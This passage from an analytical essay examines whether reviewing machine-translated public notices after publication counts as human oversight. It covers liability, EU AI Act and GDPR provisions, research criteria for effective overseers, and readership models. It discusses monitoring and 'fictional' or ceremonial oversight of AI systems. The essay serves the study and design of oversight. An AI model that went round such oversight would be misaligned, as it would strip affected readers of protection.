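When a text is already live, the agency should require the reviewer to report a critical error by phone as soon as she finds it, even if she hasn't finished checking the page. In an ordinary revision job, meeting the deadline is enough because the text is corrected before anyone reads it. With a live text, a reviewer whose deadline is nine on Wednesday morning might find a wrong instruction at ten on Tuesday morning. She could satisfy an ordinary contract by delivering the corrected file at the deadline, but the instruction would stay online for another 23 hours.

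Her agreement should also record when the text went live, which version she received, and who can take it down. Otherwise someone reading the file later could assume she was asked to approve the notice on Monday. Any statement she signs that the translation is accurate should give the date and time of her check. She should refuse to indemnify the agency against "all claims arising from the translation", because that would include Ana's claim. A narrower promise would cover only harm that happened after her check and was caused by an error she negligently left in place.

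The reviewer could have prevented only the harm from readings that came after her check. If readership of an emergency notice halves every six hours, as assumed earlier, 93.75% of the readings had happened before she opened the page, so missing the error affected at most 6.25% of them. The resident's phone call reduced that share by prompting a correction at noon on Wednesday, 38.5 hours after publication, when about 1.2% of the readings were still to come. Roughly 5.1% therefore fell between her check and the correction, or about 51 if the notice gets 1,000 readings in all.

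This leaves out people like Marta, who had read the notice but not yet drunk the water. If the reviewer had found the error, the town might have sent a corrected text message. On the earlier assumptions about how many people such a message reaches in time after 24 hours, it would have helped up to another 9.4%, so the reviewer could have prevented at most 15.6%. If the town had no way to contact readers, the limit would be 6.25%.

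These percentages describe the notice as a whole and don't directly determine what the reviewer would owe. Ana can't blame the reviewer, because she drank the water almost a day before the check. But the reviewer's mistake was one of the causes of Luis's illness, and she can't defend herself by saying that he was one of only 51. In some legal systems, he could recover his entire loss from any one of the liable parties, who would then have to divide the cost among themselves.

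The result is reversed for a page people keep reading, such as the vaccination page. If the reviewer checks it after 24 hours and misses a wrong dose, and nobody checks again, nearly all the readers the error misleads will see it after her review.

### Blaming the last person to look

After an error becomes public, the reviewer is easy to blame because her name and a timestamp are in the log, while the decision to publish unchecked may be a setting someone chose a year ago. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this in her work on accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but in Elish's cases a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

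The town can truthfully say "our reviewer missed it", and for Luis that is part of the explanation. It is the wrong explanation for Ana and almost everyone else who read the notice. The town's decisions to publish before the check and to set the 24-hour deadline account for far more of the exposure than one missed phrase.

Still, reviewers should sometimes answer for their work. She accepted a fee for a skill that nobody at the town hall had, and by marking the page she told the town it could stop worrying about it. If she had no responsibility for what she marked, she could approve pages without reading them. Readers of the vaccination page have even more reason to want her held accountable, since she may be the only person who ever compares it with the English version.

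Professional negligence law offers a workable middle position. The test in many countries is whether someone did what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done in the circumstances. Unaided professionals in the experiment by Sarti and colleagues missed more than half of the planted critical errors, so a single missed error is weak evidence of carelessness. A log showing that the reviewer spent 40 seconds on the page, or never opened the English text, would be much stronger evidence.

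The reviewer couldn't rely on that average for everything. A translator who knows she is checking a safety notice should take special care with its dates, and "until Friday" was in the first sentence. A court might reasonably expect her to catch the error, even though tired professionals miss mistakes like this.

The circumstances also include what the agency asked of her. If it expected 15,000 words a day, three times the pace the health department had planned for, it made a proper comparison unlikely. She should have objected, or recorded that she could check only the dates and doses. But a freelancer who objects may get no more work, whereas the agency can change the quota for everyone. If she were an employee, her employer would usually be liable to the people injured by her negligence. This is less certain with freelancers, which is another reason to set out the agency's liability in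 the contract.

### Once someone knows

The town's legal position changes when the resident rings at noon on Wednesday, because it can no longer say that it didn't know about the error. If it corrects the page within ten minutes, it prevents further harm and can show that it acted responsibly, though it may still owe Ana, Marta and Luis compensation. If the web team leaves the error up until Friday, everyone the page misleads in the meantime can say that the town knew and did nothing. A private company that did the same in the United States might also face punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct.

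The same would apply if the reviewer had found the error on Tuesday evening and reported it to an email address that nobody at the town checks. A court could well decide that the town knew about the error, since it had hired her to find errors and given her that address. An organisation that sets up delayed review therefore needs someone to receive the findings whenever reviewers are working.

Managers may worry that any correction will be used as evidence of fault. In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence partly protects them. It stops a claimant from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning, partly to avoid discouraging people from making things safer. Ana couldn't use Wednesday's correction to prove that the town was careless on Monday. She could use it for some other purposes, such as showing that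 a correction was feasible if the town claimed it wasn't.

The protection applies only to measures taken after the injury in question. If the town adds "until" to its glossary on Wednesday, a person injured by the same mistake the following Monday can use the glossary as evidence that the town already knew about the problem. Federal appeals courts have also tended to hold that the rule protects the repair but not the investigation that led to it, so the corrected page may be inadmissible while the reviewer's log, which records the error and when she found it, is admissible.

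The EU directive has a weaker version of the same idea. Releasing a better version of a product doesn't by itself show that the earlier one was defective. A recall doesn't create a presumption of defect either, but the court should take it into account. In Moffatt's case, Rivers recorded the employee's admission about the chatbot among the facts but didn't rely on it when he explained why the airline had been careless.

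Does all this give an organisation a reason not to look? A simple comparison helps. Let s be the share of the harm that review prevents. Let q₀ be the chance that an injured person successfully claims if nobody reviews the page, and q₁ the chance if the organisation reviews it, corrects it and tells people. Checking reduces the expected compensation if

q₁ / q₀ < 1 / (1 − s)

Reviewers check the vaccination page after 24 hours and find 70% of serious errors, and s is about 68%. Review therefore saves money unless it makes a successful claim more than about 3.2 times as likely. For the emergency notice, s is only 4.4%, so review stops saving money if it makes a successful claim about 5% more likely.

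The worry has some basis, but mainly for short-lived notices that reviewers check too late. The formula treats harm as proportional to readings, and it leaves out the reviewers' wages and the extra damages an organisation might face for deliberately avoiding knowledge. It also counts only the organisation's costs. If an injured reader never learns that the translation was wrong, she makes no claim against the town, and her uncompensated injury does not appear in the calculation.

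Some institutions keep reviewing past work despite the risk of liability. The West Virginia hospital that rereads its emergency X-rays does so in a country where patients often sue. Fear of liability may still affect other institutions.

The town can also strengthen its own incentive to check by checking sooner. If its reviewers reach the emergency notice within an hour, they can prevent up to 62% of the readings of a wrong version. Checking then lowers the town's expected liability unless it makes a successful claim more than about 2.7 times as likely.

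## Judging whether the arrangement counts as oversight

The European Union has the most explicit legal rules on human oversight of AI. Few of them apply to a translated web page, but the rules still matter to anyone judging a delayed review, because some translation does fall under them and organisations borrow their wording for systems the rules don't cover.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

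The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. These are mostly systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit, policing and asylum, plus AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 14, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

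Neither article applies yet. According to National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, still uses the old date, stating that the high-risk duties have applied since August 2026.

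Most translation will still fall outside these articles after 2027, because translation isn't one of the listed uses. Even in a listed field, the act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, and its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example. So the water notice and the health department's pages aren't high-risk. A system that translated asylum seekers' statements and also scored their credibility would probably be high-risk.

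Article 14 can be read to allow a check after the fact for a system like that. A power to "reverse" an output suggests that the output may already have had some effect. A system is also in use for months or years, so someone who reviews last week's outputs is reviewing it during use. Where lawmakers wanted a check beforehand, they required it explicitly. For example, two people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system separately before anyone acts on it.

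But Article 14 also states that the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes this to set a minimum level of effectiveness that any oversight measure has to reach. Delayed review might therefore satisfy Article 14 at a benefits office, which can reverse a wrong refusal after a week and pay the arrears, but not at an asylum office, which can't reverse a deportation so easily.

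According to Data Protection Report, deployers of ordinary translation systems must still take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate them. That may help a reviewer understand what she is checking, but it doesn't require anyone to review the output.

### The label on public-interest text

Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers public notices. A deployer that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI was involved. The deployer doesn't have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

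The European Commission (2026) explained how it reads this in guidelines adopted on 20 July. Its list of public-interest topics includes public health, and one of its examples of text that needs a label is an AI-generated storm warning from a weather institute. A water notice is hard to distinguish from that. In another example, an AI-supported translation of a human-written article needs no label because a human has reviewed it, which implies that an unreviewed translation needs one.

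A message to one person isn't "published", so a hospital's discharge sheet falls outside the rule however dangerous a mistake in it might be.

The Commission describes human review as deliberate examination of the substance by someone who knows the subject. The reviewer must at least check the facts, and checking spelling and grammar doesn't count. A post-editor who fixed only what was hard to read would therefore not qualify for the exemption. The definition doesn't mention knowledge of the source language, so a water engineer who read only the Spanish translation might qualify as a reviewer. She would still have to check the facts, and calling the waterworks about the date would reveal the error.

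Article 50 doesn't explicitly require review before publication, but its exemption covers text that "has undergone" review, and Article 50(5) requires the label at the latest when a reader is first exposed to the text. The Commission applies that deadline separately to each new reader. If the town publishes its notice at half past nine on Monday evening and checks it on Tuesday, Monday's readers see text that nobody has reviewed, so the notice needs a label on Monday despite the later check.

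The wording seems to let the town remove the label for people who open the page after the check, though the Commission doesn't discuss this case. If someone later edits the English and the AI system retranslates the page, the town has to restore the label, because under the guidelines any substantive change by AI after the human sign-off ends the exemption.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is clearer about timing. Signatories commit to policies for human review or editorial control "prior to publication", except media companies, which may rely on their existing editorial procedures. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A health department that signs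 the Code can't publish a new page without a label on the grounds that a translator will read it the next day. A department that doesn't sign could try labelling each page until it has been checked and then removing the label, but it would have to defend that interpretation of the rules on its own.

Article 50(4) is still not a test of oversight. A company that omits a required label risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but it breaks no rule in Article 50 by publishing a labelled page with the dates backwards. According to the Code, the label isn't meant to tell readers how trustworthy a text is. The Code also doesn't require signatories to document individual reviews, so a department could follow it and still have no records from which to calculate a detection rate.

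One of its requirements is still useful for delayed review. The publisher must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and publish contact details, so a resident who spots the wrong date knows who to call.

### Decisions about one person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A notice to a whole town isn't covered, because it isn't a decision about an individual. But if a benefits office's software translates applicants' letters and refuses some claims based on the translations, those refusals fall under Article 22.

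A check a week later doesn't turn the automated refusal into a human decision. Baum and Laux think the natural reading of Article 22 is that a human must be part of the decision process, in other words a gate, and only software had been involved when the refusal took effect. However, the article allows fully automated decisions that a contract makes necessary, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision, and a later review can provide that remedy.

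The UK now relies more on remedies after a decision has been made. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with rules that generally permit significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health information. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rules still apply if a clerk clicks "approve" without looking.

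This approach depends on the affected person to start the review. That can work for a refused loan, because the applicant knows about the refusal, but it works badly for translation, because people who need a translation usually can't see what is wrong with it. An applicant whose letter the software mistranslated may conclude that the office understood her and said no. A family that read "from Friday" on the mistranslated water notice has no decision to contest and no reason to ask for human review.

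### What researchers require of an overseer

Baum and Laux offer a definition that doesn't depend on any one statute. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system consciously and intervene when necessary, in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They concede that "substantially" is hard to pin down, because there is no agreed measure of what is safe enough.

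Sterz and colleagues break the idea into four conditions, which fit the town's translator quite well.

| Condition | What it requires | How a delayed review could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change the system or its effects | She emails corrections to an address that nobody reads |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise the risk and what to do about it | She sees the Spanish but not the English |
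| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | She is too exhausted to keep her attention on the page |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | She wants to protect the colleague who published the page |

They call a power that exists only on paper, such as a broken stop button, a pseudo-option. They also warn that accountability can backfire. If overseers have to justify every override in a report, some will leave errors alone. A town that makes its translator fill in a long form for each correction may therefore receive fewer corrections.

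These conditions don't require the overseer to act before the output takes effect. Sterz and colleagues list reversing faulty decisions and adjusting a system's settings among the ways of overseeing it. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so the same arrangement can be good enough for one kind of text but not for another.

Gaube and colleagues add that oversight has to be deliberate. Someone must assign the role and train the person who fills it. That person also needs the relevant information in time to use it, and a long delay can prevent this even if she is skilled and has every permission. When they tried their template for documenting oversight with a hiring system, they found that responsibility could become diffuse between the two people officially in charge. An agency's reviewer and the town's web editor could easily have the same problem, each assuming that the other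 had compared the dates.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call an arrangement "fictional human oversight" if it looks supervised but the reviewers lack the practical capacity for independent judgment. They propose testing reviewers' power instead of counting completed reviews. To tell real review from ceremonial review, they would look at how reviewers handle planted errors, how long they spend on each case, how often they escalate problems, and whether they could change outcomes.

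Their article is a perspective piece with no new data, as is fairly typical of the field. Chaturvedi and colleagues surveyed 122 studies and found that writers commonly invoke human oversight without specifying who reviews, what evidence they use, or what authority they have to overrule. Most of the mechanisms in those studies rest on argument rather than measurement. The researchers' criteria overlap a good deal, but that mostly shows that people thinking about the same problem agree.

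### Whether anyone can oversee an output that has already taken effect

On one view, a person who can't affect an output doesn't oversee it. This view is most convincing for a reader like Ana, who read the notice at ten on Monday evening and drank the water. Nothing the translator does on Tuesday can change that. Sterz and colleagues write that it isn't enough to be "a mere observer of the system", and the translator wasn't even observing when Ana read the notice. On this view, calling Tuesday's check oversight also does some harm, because the town can truthfully say that a human reviews every notice, and Ana would reasonably take that to mean that a human had reviewed hers before she read it.

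Defenders of delayed review reply that checking pages before publication often achieves little when an organisation publishes 10,000 a month. Reviewers with a backlog and pressure from managers get used to approving everything. A well-prepared reviewer who can withdraw published pages, change the glossary and switch off the system may reduce risk more than several people who approve pages routinely. Baum and Laux make a legal version of this argument. They think Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective, may protect people better than the prior human check that Article 22 seems to require, because a reviewer who approves everything can still satisfy the wording of Article 22.

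The evidence supports each view for different texts. Suppose that reviewers who approve pages before release find a share g of the serious errors, while reviewers who check d hours after release find a share p, and readership halves every h hours. Approval beforehand can prevent a share g of the readings of wrong pages, and delayed review at most p × 2^(−d/h). Delayed review therefore protects more readers only if

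g < p × 2^(−d/h)

With the health department's figures and a check after 24 hours that catches 70% of errors, the right-hand side is 4.4% for an emergency notice and 68% for a vaccination page. Delayed review would do better on emergency notices only if approvers rubber-stamped almost everything, but on vaccination pages a modest decline in their detection rate would be enough. A hurried approver who catches 30% of the errors still protects far more readers of the emergency notice than a careful reviewer does the next day, but fewer than half as many readers of the vaccination page.

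Nobody has yet tested the prediction that approval turns into rubber-stamping at high volumes, so it is unknown how much less carefully reviewers check as volume grows. Nobody has compared how many errors reviewers find before and after release, either.

The case for power over the system is stronger. Suppose 20 of the department's 50 bad pages each month come from confusing "until" with "from". If reviewers read a random monthly sample of 5% of pages and find 70% of the errors in them, they have about a 51% chance of catching at least one of those 20 in any month, and about an 88% chance within three months. If the department then removes the cause, 40% of its bad pages stop appearing. Assuming the confusion affects emergency notices as often as other pages, removing the cause helps future readers of those notices far more than correcting every notice the next day, which prevents at most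 4.4% of the bad readings.

That benefit comes from fixing the cause, however, which can be done without a late review. People who approve pages before release can record the same errors and ask for the same change. They would also see all 20 cases, whereas the sample contains one on average. Delay helps here only by letting someone read many texts side by side while no pages are waiting for approval.

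Baum and Laux give a different reason for keeping some review outside the approval process. A person who must approve outputs is part of that process and can become too familiar with it to judge it with detachment. They suggest having a structurally independent person at another level look at patterns across many outputs. For the department, this could mean requiring approval before release for some pages and having somebody else read a monthly sample.

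The view that a person can't oversee what she can't affect is plainly right for a text message that has already been sent. It is weaker for a vaccination page that most of its readers have yet to see, and for an X-ray that a second doctor rereads the next morning, when a phone call to the patient can still help.

### Six questions

The legal tests and the research criteria point to six questions for anyone judging a delayed review.

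| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Could the review still prevent a substantial share of the harm? | Page views before and after a typical correction, and what readers do with the text |
| Can the reviewer find serious errors, and does anyone measure it? | The share of planted errors she corrects, and an independent estimate of the true error rate |
| Can she withdraw a text and stop the system? | A log showing when she last did so, or a drill |
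| Do her findings change later output? | Whether the same kind of error becomes rarer |
| Does someone reach the people who saw the wrong version? | Contact lists, sent corrections and the share of people who responded |
| Is someone answerable for the gap between publication and review? | The name of the person who decided to publish first, and the written reasons |

"Substantial" needs to be defined by a number, and choosing that number is partly a matter of judgment. One reasonable minimum is that at least half of the readings should still be to come when the correction appears. In the readership model, this means correcting the page within one halving time, which is six hours for the emergency notice and 30 days for the vaccination page. A text that can do irreversible harm in a single reading needs a stricter limit, whatever its average readership.

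Review counts as oversight of a particular text only if it happens soon enough, detects errors and comes with the power to withdraw the text. The answers can't simply be added up into a score, because a reviewer who finds every error but can't change the page doesn't protect readers, and neither does one who has full access but notices nothing. Contacting readers can make up for some of the delay, if the organisation knows who they are.

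Oversight of the system has different requirements. The reviewer must find errors, and her findings must change what the system produces, but she doesn't have to find the errors in time to fix the texts she reads. She must also be able to stop the system, or quickly reach someone who can, because retraining it or giving it a new glossary may take weeks.

Both kinds need an answer to the last question. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if she has causal power, adequate knowledge and self-control with respect to it. The translator who starts work on Tuesday has no causal power over what people read on Monday night, so the answer has to name the manager who chose to publish before review.

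People themselves also seem to feel less responsible when they have no meaningful choice. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. If reviewers react the same way, naming a powerless reviewer on the form may not even make her more careful.

### The health department's three arrangements

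The health department could have reviewers read a random 5% of its pages on the last day of each month, but not let them take any down. It could have them check every page within 24 hours of release, with the power to take it down. Or it could require their approval before a page is released. In each hypothetical case, the reviewers find 70% of the serious errors in what they read, the department measures this rate, and a named manager is responsible for the timing of the review.

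| | Monthly 5% sample, no power to withdraw | Full check within 24 hours, with that power | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pages read | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Emergency notice: readings still to come at the check | About 1% on average | 6.25% | 100% |
| Emergency notice: most bad readings the check can prevent | 0% | 4.4% | 70% |
| Vaccination page: readings still to come at the check | About 72% on average | 97.7% | 100% |
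| Vaccination page: most bad readings the check can prevent | 0% | 68% | 70% |

(The averages for the sample assume that pages go up evenly over a 30-day month. The figures for the full check assume that it comes at the 24-hour limit. The last column leaves out what people lose while they wait.)

The monthly sample isn't oversight of either text. Almost everyone who will read the emergency notice has done so by the end of the month, so giving the reviewers a login to withdraw it would change almost nothing. The missing login matters more for the vaccination page, because most of its readers come later. Even with a login, a 5% sample could prevent at most about 2.5% of the bad readings, because the reviewers don't read the other 95% of pages. To oversee vaccination pages, the department would have to let its reviewers withdraw them and have the reviewers read far more of them.

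Reviewing a sample of live output can count as oversight of the AI system if somebody is obliged to act on the findings and has the authority to change or stop the system. If the findings go into a quarterly report and the same errors return the next month, the review is record-keeping. A department could check which it has by looking up what happened after the last three serious errors in its log.

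**The full check within 24 hours** counts as oversight of the vaccination page. The reviewer sees the page when 97.7% of its readings are still to come, and she can remove any error she finds at once. The share of bad readings she can prevent depends heavily on her detection rate. If she detects 44% of errors, as the unaided professionals did in the planted-error experiment, that share falls from 68% to 43%. Claiming either figure requires measuring her detection rate.

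For the emergency notice, the same check by the same people with the same powers counts as correction rather than oversight, because 93.75% of the readings have already happened by the 24-hour limit. The department should send a corrected text message, which could raise the share of harm that review prevents from 4.4% to about 11%, on the earlier assumptions about whom it reaches. Nearly nine tenths of the bad readings would still remain. The department can learn from such a check and may owe readers the correction, but it shouldn't tell them that a human oversees its emergency notices.

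The verdict changes if the department pays an on-call translator who checks each notice within an hour of publication. About 89% of the readings are still to come at that point, and she can prevent up to 62% of the bad ones. By the halving-time rule, her check counts as oversight of the notice, even though it happens after publication. It still wouldn't protect Ana if she opened the notice in its first few minutes, so someone has to be responsible for that hour too.

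**Approval before release** passes the test for both texts, provided that the reviewers actually read them. Baum and Laux wouldn't call it oversight on that ground alone, because they see the approver as a gate and an overseer as someone who can correct the process from outside it, though one person may hold both roles. On these figures, approval before release is also the better choice for the vaccination page, because it takes the same 30 reviewers as the full check after release, prevents slightly more harm, and makes readers wait at most a day. This matters most for a page that contains a dose or a contraindication, where even the 23 or so early readings of a wrong version could injure someone. The delayed check also passes the test for the vaccination page, but the department gains very little from the delay. In the United States, the civil rights office would probably expect a translator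 to review many of these pages before release anyway.

Requiring approval before publication, within 24 hours, would pass the same test for the emergency notice but would still be a bad policy. Suppose each notice gets 1,000 readings and 0.5% of notices contain a serious error. If notices are published immediately, the first 24 hours bring, on average, about 933 readings of a correct notice and five of a wrong one. Holding each notice for a day prevents those five readings, but it also prevents the 933. Someone who finds no warning in her language may drink the water, just as she would after reading a notice with the wrong date.

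The choice is much less clear if a translator can approve the notice within an hour. Waiting would keep the notice from about 109 readers, some of whom would come back, but it would give the translator a chance to catch the error before anyone acted on it. If the department can reach a translator that quickly, it can either wait for approval or publish the notice and accept that readers may see the error for a short time. Otherwise, it should publish the notice with a label, send it to the first available translator, and name the manager who decided not to pay for a night shift.
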